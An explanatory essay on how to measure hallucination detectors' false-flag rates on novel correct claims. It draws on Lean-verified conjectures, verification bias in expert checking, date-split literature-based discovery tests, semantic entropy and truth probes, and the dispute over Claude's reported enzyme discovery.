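Erdős problem 74 is a conjecture of the second kind. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give connected points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be as close to bipartite as one liked and still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that no such graph exists once the closeness requirement is strict enough, because three colours then suffice. The conjecture is therefore labelled false, and a search for examples could not have supplied that label.

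The labelled conjectures are therefore a skewed sample. Suppose 100 true and 100 false conjectures about all numbers are open, and provers settle 20 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. A model that called every conjecture true would be right on half of all 200, but on only a quarter of the 80 with labels. The skew could go the other way in another set. In OEIS Open's runs on a random subset of 100 conjectures, proofs and disproofs appear to have been about equally common, at roughly 14% to 23% of the subset each.

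The bigger shortage is of false answers. Models in these projects submit proofs, so an accepted submission is always a correct answer. A rejected one shows only that the proof failed, and the claim may still be true. A test needs false answers because a detector that never flags anything would have a perfect false-flag rate.

There are at least three ways to get them.

- **The opposite claim.** Every settled conjecture supplies a true statement and a false one, since either the conjecture or its negation is wrong. The 147 settled OEIS conjectures would give 147 of each. These are handed statements, though, and the models didn't necessarily believe them.
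- **Questions with a value for an answer.** Formal Conjectures includes questions such as "What is the smallest n with this property?" and keeps the answer separate from the proof. Once Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 42, every other number a model proposed is false. Someone still has to check that the answer is informative, because Lean might accept a value that merely restates the question.
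- **Objects that a program can test.** Some problems ask for a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems has a purpose-built program to check the candidates for each one. A candidate that fails is a false answer straight away. These programs can be wrong, however, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

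Correct answers also have a selection problem. A correct claim gets a label only if somebody finds a proof within the budget, so the labelled ones are easier to prove than the rest. A model is probably more certain of these easier claims, in which case an uncertainty detector would flag a smaller share of them than of all correct claims.

### Errors in formal statements

The kernel doesn't check whether a Lean statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Formal Conjectures once defined a type of polynomial by requiring all its coefficients to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and the coefficients beyond the highest power in use are all zero, which is even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

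Firsching and colleagues report 291 corrected errors of this general kind. In 140, the formaliser misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and in 103 the mistake concerned how Lean represents numbers and other objects. In another 39, the informal source left something unstated or was wrong. The table gives four cases, one from OEIS Open and three from work on Erdős's problems.

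| Conjecture | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OEIS A145062 (two sequences are the same apart from a shift) | The formal version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first | A model proved it for $3 |
| Erdős 728 | The source omitted an upper bound | The literal statement was trivial |
| Erdős 124 | The formal version had an unintended extra condition | The proof didn't use the condition, so the result stood |
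| Erdős 741, first part | "Density" can mean several things | One reading is false, another is true, and a third is open |

An error in the formal statement can corrupt a label in either direction. If the statement is too weak, Lean may accept a proof of something easier than the conjecture, and the claim "the conjecture is true" is labeled correct without having been proved. The test would then count a detector's flag on that claim as a false flag. If the statement omits a necessary condition, Lean may accept a refutation even though the conjecture is true, and a detector would get credit for flagging a correct claim.

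The best measured error rate comes from an audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures, which found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. The audit covered only solved problems and supporting material. Errors could be more common in open conjectures, since nobody has yet worked through a full proof and noticed the mistakes.

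The OEIS evidence is more reassuring. When Tsoukalas's team settled 44 of the conjectures, a person reviewed all 44 statements and found no errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6.6% at 95% confidence. Adamczewski did not review the statements further and thinks at least some are probably wrong. He rechecked Opus 4.8's accepted submissions with Comparator, which rejected those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect.

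An informal reading of a formal statement can matter a lot. Tsoukalas's system settled nine formal statements about Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that these covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the system had settled only a variant of the question.

Faulty statements are also likely to be over-represented among settled conjectures, because a trivial statement is easy to settle. Suppose that 50 of 500 statements are faulty, and that provers settle 30 of the faulty ones and 108 of the 450 sound ones. Faulty statements would then make up 22% of the labelled set, compared with 10% of the original 500.

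A researcher could avoid the problem by showing the detector only the Lean statement. The label would then be right even if that statement didn't match the intended conjecture. This would suit a detector that reads Lean well, but we would learn less about how detectors treat claims in ordinary language. Otherwise, an expert can compare the formal and informal versions after a conjecture has been settled, as Firsching and colleagues do for any result on an open conjecture. Only settled conjectures need this review, so even OEIS Open would require just 147 comparisons, mostly of statements about whole numbers and elementary operations.

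### Running a detector on the settled conjectures

Formal Conjectures, OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős all score systems that look for proofs, and none reports how a hallucination detector rated the claims. The nearest thing to a detector is part of AlphaProof Nexus, the system Tsoukalas's team used. During the search, a language model ranks unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system develops the highly ranked ones further. Comparing these rankings with the proofs that Lean eventually accepted would show how often the model gave a low rank to an approach that worked.

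The settled conjectures are enough for a first test. A researcher could ask a model for its verdict on each one, run the detector on the verdict, and score the flags against the Lean results. The model and any model inside the detector would need training cutoffs earlier than the solutions. This is still possible, since Epoch's evaluations of the Erdős set include no model with a published cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the 68 had been solved.

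With handed statements, OEIS Open would supply 147 correct claims. That is enough to estimate a detector's false-flag rate to within about eight percentage points. If the detector flagged none of the claims, its true rate would be unlikely to exceed 2%. Both figures assume the claims are independent, which is optimistic because Sun alone proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures. Many of the claims are also obscure. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so an evidence checker might flag a claim because nobody has written about the subject rather than because the claim is new.

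The Erdős set has the opposite weakness. Mathematicians have worked on most of its problems for decades, but it would supply only 17 correct claims, the same number as First Proof's second batch. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-flag rate of 16%.

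## The case for scoring claims after they have been checked

Lean can't check whether a drug suppresses a gene or when a road was built. People have to label most claims by running an experiment, searching an archive or working through an argument, and they can do this only after a model has made the claim. The fifth kind of test uses these later labels and has four steps.

1. **Store the answer** on the day the model gives it, with the question, the date and the model's version.
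2. **Store the detector's score** and its threshold, so that nobody can adjust either later.
3. **Wait** for people to check the answer without seeing the score.
4. **Count the flags** on the answers that turn out to be correct, and calculate the false-flag rate.

The main argument for waiting until claims have been checked is that the test can use novel correct answers instead of stand-ins. Exam answers are already known, facts published after a training cutoff are known by the time of the test, and First Proof and Lean cover little outside mathematics. A store of scored claims could include proposals from chemistry or history, and a correct one could be new to everyone. Nie and colleagues make a similar argument for scoring models on unsolved questions. Somebody wants the answer to each question, so every solution is useful, and people can add verdicts for as long as the questions stay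 open. Researchers could also use the same stored answers to score detectors.

### What people found when they checked the answers

Nie and colleagues started from about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites. They kept only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted many views and votes. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or easy, and people chose the final 500. Of these, 308 come from two mathematics sites.

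A correct answer to one of the 500 questions would not always be novel. For example, one asker wants to identify a short story about an assassin released from a prison planet, and the story's author presumably knows which it is. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved because few people have tried them. Two have since been solved by hand, one by the researchers and one by a Stack Exchange user.

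Eight models answered the 500 questions, and their answers went through the pipeline of three checks run by o3, which had flagged about two thirds of the correct answers to Humanity's Last Exam. At least one answer passed on 144 of the questions. Nie and colleagues then asked experts and the people who had posted the questions to check the answers that passed. By September 2025 they had verdicts on 91 of the 144 questions, and 10 of those had been answered correctly. Six of the 10 were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, programming, statistics and the history of computing.

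The counts for each model are more useful for testing a detector, because several models' answers to one question could pass.

| Model | Answers that passed | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
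| Total | 193 | 106 | 11 |

About one in ten of the checked answers was correct. The 11 correct answers covered 10 questions, presumably because two models solved the same one. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The validator missed these because it relied on reasoning models that don't specialise in browsing the web. An evidence checker that only looked up each citation could have caught some of these answers before an expert had to read them.

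Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026, *About Unsolved Questions*, the home page of UQ's public platform where people review the answers, still listed 10 solved questions. The page had added GPT-5, which had the highest pass rate of any model. The validator had passed 88 of GPT-5's answers, but reviewers had confirmed none of them.

### Why these checks give no false-flag rate

The eight models gave 4,000 answers, and the validator flagged 3,807 of them. Nie and colleagues sought verdicts only on the other 193. This was sensible for finding solutions, but any correct answers the validator wrongly flagged are among the 3,807, so none of them received a verdict. The false-flag rate calculated from these verdicts would be 0/11, or 0%, and it would be 0% for any validator, however many correct answers it rejected.

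The real rate depends on how many flagged answers are correct. If the unchecked answers that passed are correct as often as the checked ones, about 20 of the 193 are correct. The table shows the results of different assumptions about the flagged answers.

| Share of flagged answers that are correct | Correct answers flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 19 | 49% |
| 1% | 38 | 66% |
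| 3% | 114 | 85% |

The rate in the third row matches the validator's rate on the exam. But someone reading through the flagged answers would not easily notice the difference between one correct answer in a thousand and one in a hundred, even though that difference raises the false-flag rate from 16% to 66%.

One small check did include flagged answers. Reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions and found one correct answer among the 100. Nie and colleagues report that three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers passed the validator, and that the reviewers agreed with the validator on 23 of Gemini's 25 answers. These figures are consistent only if the correct answer was one of the three that passed, so the reviewers found no correct answers among the 97 that were flagged.

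Even if 3% of such answers were correct, a sample of 97 could contain none (last row of the table). The reviewers were also rating the validator's written reasoning, so they may not have judged the answers independently of it. The public platform has a similar problem, because it shows the validator's verdict next to each answer.

A larger random sample would help, but it would take more expert time. Three hundred flagged answers would be nearly three times as many answers as people have checked so far. If 1% of flagged answers are correct, experts who read 300 would find about three. The 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate would then run from about 39% to 85%, even if the number of correct answers that passed were known exactly.

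### Correcting for selective checking

When experts check a larger share of the answers a detector passed than of those it flagged, the raw counts are misleading. This error, called verification bias, arises whenever a detector's verdict influences which answers people check.

Suppose a detector passes 100 answers and flags 900. Experts check all 100 passed answers and find 10 correct. They also check a random sample of 90 flagged answers and find 2 correct.

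| Detector's verdict | Answers | Checked | Correct among those checked | Estimated correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 20 |

The experts found 12 correct answers, 2 of them flagged, so the raw false-flag rate is 2/12, or 17%. But they read only a tenth of the flagged answers, so each correct one they found among them counts as ten. The corrected rate is 20/30, or 67%.

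In symbols, let $N_P$ and $N_F$ be the numbers of answers passed and flagged, and let $c_P$ and $c_F$ be the shares that experts find correct among the checked answers in each group. Then

$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{N_F\,c_F}{N_P\,c_P + N_F\,c_F}.$$

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests, where the problem is common. A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if his blood test is above a threshold, so doctors know little about cancer in men with lower results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented screening programme for 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

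For detectors, a cancer corresponds to a correct answer and a normal scan to a flagged answer, since a normal scan usually means that nobody looks further. By the raw counts, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%, but after the correction it misses 43%. The scan correctly clears 58% of healthy people by the raw counts and 91% after the correction.

Medical statisticians call the raw calculation a complete-case analysis, because it drops everyone without a biopsy. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests given to the same people. A researcher comparing three detectors on the same claims would need a similar correction if a pass from any of them could send a claim to the experts.

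#### A few correct answers can decide the result

The corrected rate of 67% depends on two answers. If the experts had found one correct answer among the 90 instead of two, the rate would have been 50%. With three it would have been 75%, and with none it would have been zero. The corrected rate is much less biased than the raw one, but it is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of roughly 35% to 87%.

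Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, meaning that the test missed no cancers. Of the 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination. If one woman with a negative test had turned out to have cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

AUROC estimates also become imprecise when few claims are checked. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75, in which about 10% had the definitive test and people with higher scores were more likely to have it. Over 2,000 repetitions, estimates corrected for this selective testing were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise. When 60% had it, the range narrowed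 to 0.71 to 0.79. Thousands of stored claims may therefore provide very little information about a detector if people have checked only a few of the flagged ones.

#### The assumption behind the correction

The correction assumes that, among answers with the same verdict from the detector, whether somebody checks an answer does not depend on whether it is correct. Statisticians call this "missing at random". *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a weaker assumption that also allows checking to depend on other recorded information, such as a patient's scans. For model answers, that information could include the field, the answer's length and which model wrote it.

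Volunteers would probably violate even the weaker form. Suppose the 900 flagged answers contain 20 correct ones, and people read the 90 that look most promising to them. If those 90 include 12 of the 20, the formula counts each as ten and gives a false-flag rate of 120/130, or 92%, when the true rate is 67%. If people instead read the answers that looked easiest to refute, they might find no correct ones, and the formula would give 0%. Records seldom show why an answer looked promising to a particular expert, so nobody could correct for it afterwards.

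Drawing the flagged answers at random makes the assumption true by design. Some answers can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher sets the chances in advance. For example, experts could read one in three of the answers just above the threshold for a flag and one in thirty of the rest, then count each correct answer as three or thirty, respectively. This could save many readings if most false flags are close to the threshold. But if the detector gives new truths scores far above the threshold, experts would read few of these important cases.

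### Claims that nobody has settled yet

Picking answers at random avoids bias in which ones people check, but they may not be able to settle all of them. People can refute an answer in a minute if it cites an invented paper, but confirming one can take weeks of work or an experiment. Nie and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their checked answers are skewed towards wrong ones.

The validator's false-flag rate therefore also depends on the 87 answers that passed but have no verdict. Assuming 1% of the flagged answers are correct, the rate is 66% if the 87 resemble the checked answers, 78% if all 87 are wrong, and 28% if all are right. Neither extreme is likely, but the skew that Nie and colleagues describe suggests that the unchecked answers are somewhat more likely to be correct than the checked ones, which would put the rate below 66%.

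GPT-5 has 88 passes and no confirmed solutions on the platform, which people could easily misread as 88 failures. The tally doesn't show how many of the 88 anyone has checked, and if they were as good as the earlier models' answers, about nine would be correct. Marking unchecked claims as false would repeat the mistake of the careless answer key. The same applies to OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs until somebody checks them.

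As with conjectures, people label the correct claims that are easiest to confirm first. Suppose 60 of 100 correct claims are easy to confirm and 40 are hard, and a detector flags 20% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Its false-flag rate across all 100 claims is 40%. After a year, people have confirmed 50 easy claims and 10 hard ones. The detector flagged 10 of those easy claims and 7 of the hard ones, so its measured rate is 17/60, or 28%. That rate would rise slowly as people confirmed more of the hard claims, but most readers would have seen only the first figure.

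It would be more honest to publish the number of unsettled claims with every rate, and to calculate the rate twice, first counting all the unsettled claims as correct and then counting them all as false. When few claims are settled, the two figures will be far apart. Setting a deadline in advance would also help, since otherwise a developer could announce the result on whatever day it looked best.

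Labels can also come from people who solve the questions independently, which avoids verification bias. A solution to one of the 500 questions can be used to label every model's stored answer to it, including the flagged ones. This works best for questions with a short, definite answer, since someone still has to check a proof. People have solved only two of the questions, which is too few for a test, and they will tend to solve the easier ones first. But storing answers to thousands of open questions would yield such labels without anyone paying for them.

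### Date-split tests of literature-based discovery

Researchers in literature-based discovery, who use programs to find connections that no single paper states, have faced this problem for decades. The field's founding example dates from 1986, when Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder. He proposed that fish oil might help treat the disease, and a clinical trial later supported him.

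Programs of this kind can propose millions of connections, too many to wait for laboratories to test them all. The standard shortcut is to give the program only the literature up to a past date and score its proposals against later publications, which are already available. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, traces this method to a 2001 system by Dimitar Hristovski's group and says that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt turned it into a general procedure in 2009.

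Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran one of the largest such tests.

1. A program extracted relations between medical terms, such as "X treats Y", from every article in the Medline database up to the end of 2005.
2. Their system proposed every pair of terms that shared a linking term but had no direct relation.
3. Filters removed pairs that seemed uninformative.
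4. The researchers compared the remaining pairs with 1,193,495 relations that first appeared between 2006 and 2015.

A filter that discards proposals works much like a hallucination detector, although these filters are meant to remove uninformative links, not false ones. Preiss and Stevenson report precision and recall for the whole system, but their counts also give a false-flag rate for each filter. The first row of the table is the baseline, in which the system only merged synonyms.

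| Filter | Pairs kept | Kept pairs that appeared later | Share of later-appearing pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged only | 1,049 million | 526,363 | – |
| Types of term excluded by hand | 387 million | 268,327 | 49% |
| Only a few chosen types allowed | 243 million | 190,072 | 64% |
| Links between highly connected terms cut | 131 million | 213,193 | 59% |

The last filter dropped 59% of the pairs that later appeared in print. That is a high false-flag rate, but the filter dropped 87% of all pairs, so it did much better than discarding pairs at random. It also kept more of the pairs that later appeared than the filter above it did, while keeping far fewer pairs overall.

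The calculation is possible because the filters had no influence on the labels. Scientists who published between 2006 and 2015 had never seen the system's proposals, so whether a filter would keep or drop a pair could not affect whether they confirmed it. The checks on the 500 unsolved questions were not independent of the filters.

Only 0.16% of the pairs kept by the last filter appeared later. Some of the others may be true but undiscovered, as with TruthHypo's "no relation" pairs. Preiss and Stevenson also note that some true connections are never published because everyone considers them obvious. Some studies ignore these possibilities. *Literature Mining for the Discovery of Hidden Connections* made proposals from abstracts published before 2000 and scored them using later abstracts, up to May 2007. It counted every pair without enough later evidence as having no true relationship, and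 used those pairs to calculate an AUROC.

A false-flag rate is less vulnerable to this error because it uses only the pairs that turned out to be correct. But those pairs need to be a fair sample of all the true ones, and they probably aren't. Scientists investigate connections that seem plausible to them, so a detector that favors the same connections will look better than it should.

The later literature is also a poor guide to what counts as a discovery. Moreau objects that many studies count any two terms that later occur together as a discovery. By that standard, pairing Ebola virus with professional burnout is a discovery, and so is pairing Alzheimer's disease with the elderly. Preiss and Stevenson used extracted relations, which are stricter, but a sentence in an abstract can still be wrong.

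### A date-split test with language models

The same design is harder to use with a language model, which may have read the later papers during training. Choi (2026) dealt with this in *ShadowMiner v1* by choosing a recent cutoff date. ShadowMiner reads AI papers and proposes research hypotheses. Choi gave it only papers from before 1 January 2026, which was ten days after the release of the model that wrote the hypotheses. OpenAI's o3 then looked for later papers that took the same core approach to the same problem. It found a match for 40 of the 103 hypotheses, or 39%.

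In a control test, o3 compared each hypothesis with papers on an unrelated topic and reported only one match in 103, so it wasn't reporting matches regardless of topic. The dates are less certain, because 13 of the 40 matches came from sources that record a journal or conference date, and some of those papers may have been online before 2026.

ShadowMiner also has something close to a validator, a panel of language models that scores each hypothesis for soundness, support and other qualities, and labels it as new or already covered by existing work. Choi found that the overall score did not predict which hypotheses would appear. Those that appeared had higher average scores in some topics and lower ones in others. Part of the reason may be that the score rewards novelty, while hypotheses labelled "new" appeared less often (24 of 71) than those labelled "exists" (12 of 21), though that difference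 could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

A match means that somebody pursued the same idea, whether or not it worked, and the lack of one may only mean that nobody had published on it within a few months. The matches therefore don't show that the new hypotheses were more often false. Choi suggests that hypotheses labelled "exists" may belong to busier areas of research, where a matching paper is more likely to appear soon. To turn the 40 matches into labels for a detector, someone would have to read each paper and record whether its results supported the prediction.

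## Whether an answer new to the model can stand in for an answer new to everyone

Facts that postdate training are the largest supply of answers that a model can't have read, so researchers would like to use them in place of novel correct answers, and they have a good argument for it. A drug effect discovered in 2026 was still new to everyone when developers finished collecting the training data for a 2025 model, and nothing learned since can change that model.

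The argument against substituting answers new only to the model is that a model reaches a sound discovery by reasoning from what it learned in training or read in its prompt. A model from 2025 could not work out who won a close election in 2026, so if it names the winner, it has guessed.

Here, a model has grounds for an answer when its training data and prompt contain enough to recall the answer or work it out. There are four cases, depending on whether the model has grounds for the answer and whether people know it.

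| | People know the answer | Nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has grounds for it** | Ordinary test questions; a recent finding that follows from older papers | A sound discovery by the model |
| **The model has no grounds for it** | Many facts that postdate training, such as an election result | A lucky guess |

Many post-cutoff facts differ from the discoveries they are supposed to represent, both because people already know them and because a model could not infer them from older research. Some are closer to discoveries, such as the relations in TruthHypo, which a model could infer from older research. People already know these too, and how much that matters depends on what the detector uses as input.

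### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Suppose a model has to name the gene that a certain drug suppresses, and no paper contains the answer. The model works it out correctly in nine of ten samples and names another gene once. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. A detector that flags anything above 1 nat would pass the answer. If the model names the right gene once and nine different wrong genes in the other samples, the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and the detector flags the right answer along with the wrong ones.

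Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If $k$ of the ten samples agree and the others all differ, the formula simplifies to

$$SE = \ln 10 - \frac{k}{10}\ln k.$$

| Samples that give the right answer | Semantic entropy | Verdict at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | Pass |
| 7 | 0.94 | Pass |
| 5 | 1.50 | Flag |
| 3 | 1.97 | Flag |
| 1 | 2.30 | Flag |

These numbers would be the same if a laboratory had published the gene last month, because the score depends only on the ten samples, and the model that produced them finished training before then. So a fact published after the model's training cutoff and a discovery new to everyone get the same score if the model repeats them equally often and its other answers are spread in the same way.

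A model that has grounds for an answer may still not repeat it. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts. If a model reaches a difficult conclusion that rarely and gives scattered answers the rest of the time, semantic entropy can't distinguish its success from a lucky guess. The same would be true of a hard problem solved in 1950.

An evidence checker that looks for direct support would flag the answer in both gene examples, because no document reports that the drug suppresses the gene, whether the model reached that answer nine times or once. The checker's result depends on whether anyone has published the answer. If it searches a current library, it finds support for a post-cutoff fact but none for a discovery, so the test could show a false-flag rate near zero for a checker that rejects every discovery. If the library ends before the first report of the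 fact, neither the fact nor the discovery has direct support.

### Truth or familiarity

Probes are harder to place in the table because experiments by Cheang and colleagues suggested that they may respond to familiarity instead of truth.

Kim and colleagues sorted models' false answers by whether the model could answer correctly when they varied the prompt and the randomness of the output. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions. For each question, they used 30 paraphrases, several versions of the instructions and five randomness settings. If any combination produced the right answer, the model evidently had the knowledge but had failed to use it. If none did, the knowledge was probably absent or inaccessible. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels.

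They did this twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with instructions that also invited the model to say "I don't know". The table gives the results for seven detectors that estimate uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure is based on the labels from the run without the invitation, and the second on the labels from the run with it.

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Mean risk score | Miss rate |
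|---|---|---|---|
| Some rewording produces the right answer | 62%, 64% | 0.43, 0.42 | 35.6%, 35.9% |
| Always wrong, and the model never admits doubt | 36%, 4% | 0.54, 0.42 | 34.2%, 50.4% |
| Always wrong, but the model sometimes admits doubt | 2%, 32% | 0.61, 0.57 | 22.9%, 30.8% |

All of these answers are false, so a detector that responded only to truth should score the rows about the same. But the average score was highest for questions on which the model would express doubt under at least one wording. The detectors saw only the original question, so they weren't just detecting an "I don't know" given in response to a rewording. We would expect this difference in scores if the detectors respond partly to whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

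The seven detectors' scores vary widely around the averages, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Detectors that use internal activations caught more of the persistent errors than of the errors that rewording could fix. This is also consistent with a signal of missing knowledge, although other differences between the two kinds of question could explain the result.

A correct answer that the model has no grounds for might well get a high score for the same reason, though this is an inference, because the comparison contains no correct answers. The results are much less informative about a discovery that the model has worked out. In that case, the model may have all the facts it needs but never have seen the conclusion, which rarely happens with short trivia questions.

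*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), the other study, examines how probes handle statements the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that most probes are trained only on true and false statements, so they have no category for the unknown. To test the consequences, they wrote 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, uses of medicines and meanings of words. Of these, 6,252 concern invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so they label such statements neither true nor false for the model.

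They ran the statements through 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared several ways of classifying them.

- **Probes trained on true and false statements.** Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave three such probes a way to abstain. A statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one of the labels "true" and "false" was plausible, judging by the probe's scores on other examples. Even so, the probes often confidently called invented statements true or false. They also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on.
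- **A probe with three categories.** Their own method, sAwMIL, trains one classifier for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", and uses the activations at every token instead of only the last. It did better than the other probes, both on the subject it had learned from and on new ones.
- **Asking the model directly.** Models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, said "false" too often. A validator that consists of a single prompt could have the same bias, and would then flag many true statements that its model knows nothing about.

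The directions that sAwMIL found for "true" and "false" were not opposites. A measure of how many independent directions they span averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas opposites would have scored 1. So if a probe doesn't classify a statement as true, that doesn't mean the model's activations represent it as false.

This makes the usual two-way probe poorly suited to classifying post-cutoff facts for which the model has no grounds. For the model, such a fact is neither true nor false, but the probe has to label it one or the other, for reasons that have little to do with truth. A three-way probe could return "unknown", which would be more accurate, but its users would still have to decide whether to flag those answers.

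Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as true for a model when the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough. That would include a discovery that follows from known facts. But the true statements they tested were simple facts from reference databases, many of which the models had probably read, and they didn't test conclusions that a model had to derive.

The probe may also have learned to recognise strange invented names, such as "Staakess", instead of missing knowledge. A discovery about a well-known drug and a well-known gene would contain no such names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation and suggest facts from after the training cutoff as a more natural alternative.

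Arithmetic would allow an easy test of whether a probe responds to a model's grounds for an answer or to the answer's familiarity. Probably few people, if any, have written that 48,317 + 26,905 = 75,222, but many models can work it out. A researcher could take sums that a model reliably gets right and compare the probe's false-flag rate on rare sums with its rate on common ones such as 7 + 5 = 12. A much higher rate on the rare sums would suggest that the probe responds to familiarity, at least in arithmetic.

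### How anyone knows that an answer was new

Whether people know the answer, the table's other dimension, is also less clear than it looks. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) reports that language models tend to find forgotten proofs in the mathematical literature and present them as original. A proof that the start-up Axiom Math had presented as new turned out to be the result of a literature search. In the sample of 100 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, 3 of the 17 settled ones already had solutions in the literature.

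Like leakage in a post-cutoff test, such mistakes usually make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 correct answers that the researcher believes are new to the model, but the model has read 18 of them (about the same proportion as 3 in 17). If the detector flags 10% of those 18 and 60% of the 82 that the model hasn't read, the measured false-flag rate will be 51% instead of 60%.

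#### The enzyme system that Claude found

A dispute in biology shows how difficult it can be to establish that an answer was new. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system. (CRISPR is a bacterial defence mechanism that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.)

According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000, selected about 3,500 for closer analysis and narrowed these to 20. One copy noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for one of the enzymes. Claude compared the pattern with known systems and searched the scientific literature for earlier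 descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then began laboratory experiments.

Anthropic claimed that only part of the finding was new, namely the repeats and an additional protein whose function is unknown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

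Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same thing and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre and his team had worked on the system for years without publishing, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He told an interviewer that the overlap went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses, and that Claude had had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages.

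Mestre told CNN, in a report that Scripps News published as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he can't demonstrate that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He raised the possibility that information about his research had entered the training data. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that no established evidence shows that it used Mestre's unpublished research.

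The different accounts put the finding in different places.

- If the model learned about the system from Mestre's files, its answer was recall, and the case is useless as a test of how detectors treat new truths.
- If Claude found the system in the DNA data without his files, it made the discovery independently, but people in Copenhagen already knew the answer.
- If the two findings turn out to differ in some important way, Claude's may have been new to everyone.

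Only the last would be a novel correct answer in the strict sense. The difference between the second and third accounts matters a great deal for scientific credit but makes almost no difference to a detector. Files in Copenhagen can't affect a probe, the agreement between Claude's samples or a search of published papers unless their contents reach the model or the library. A test therefore only needs answers that are missing from the training data, the prompt and every source the detector can consult, even if someone already knows them. First Proof chose its unpublished lemmas to meet this condition.

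Mestre's claim could even help with the label, because if his group reached the same finding independently, that is evidence that the pattern Claude reported is real. It wouldn't establish what the system does. In the Scripps News report, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says the preliminary results don't demonstrate gene editing. A researcher could label the claim that the repeats occur beside the enzyme's gene, but would have to leave a claim about gene editing unlabelled.

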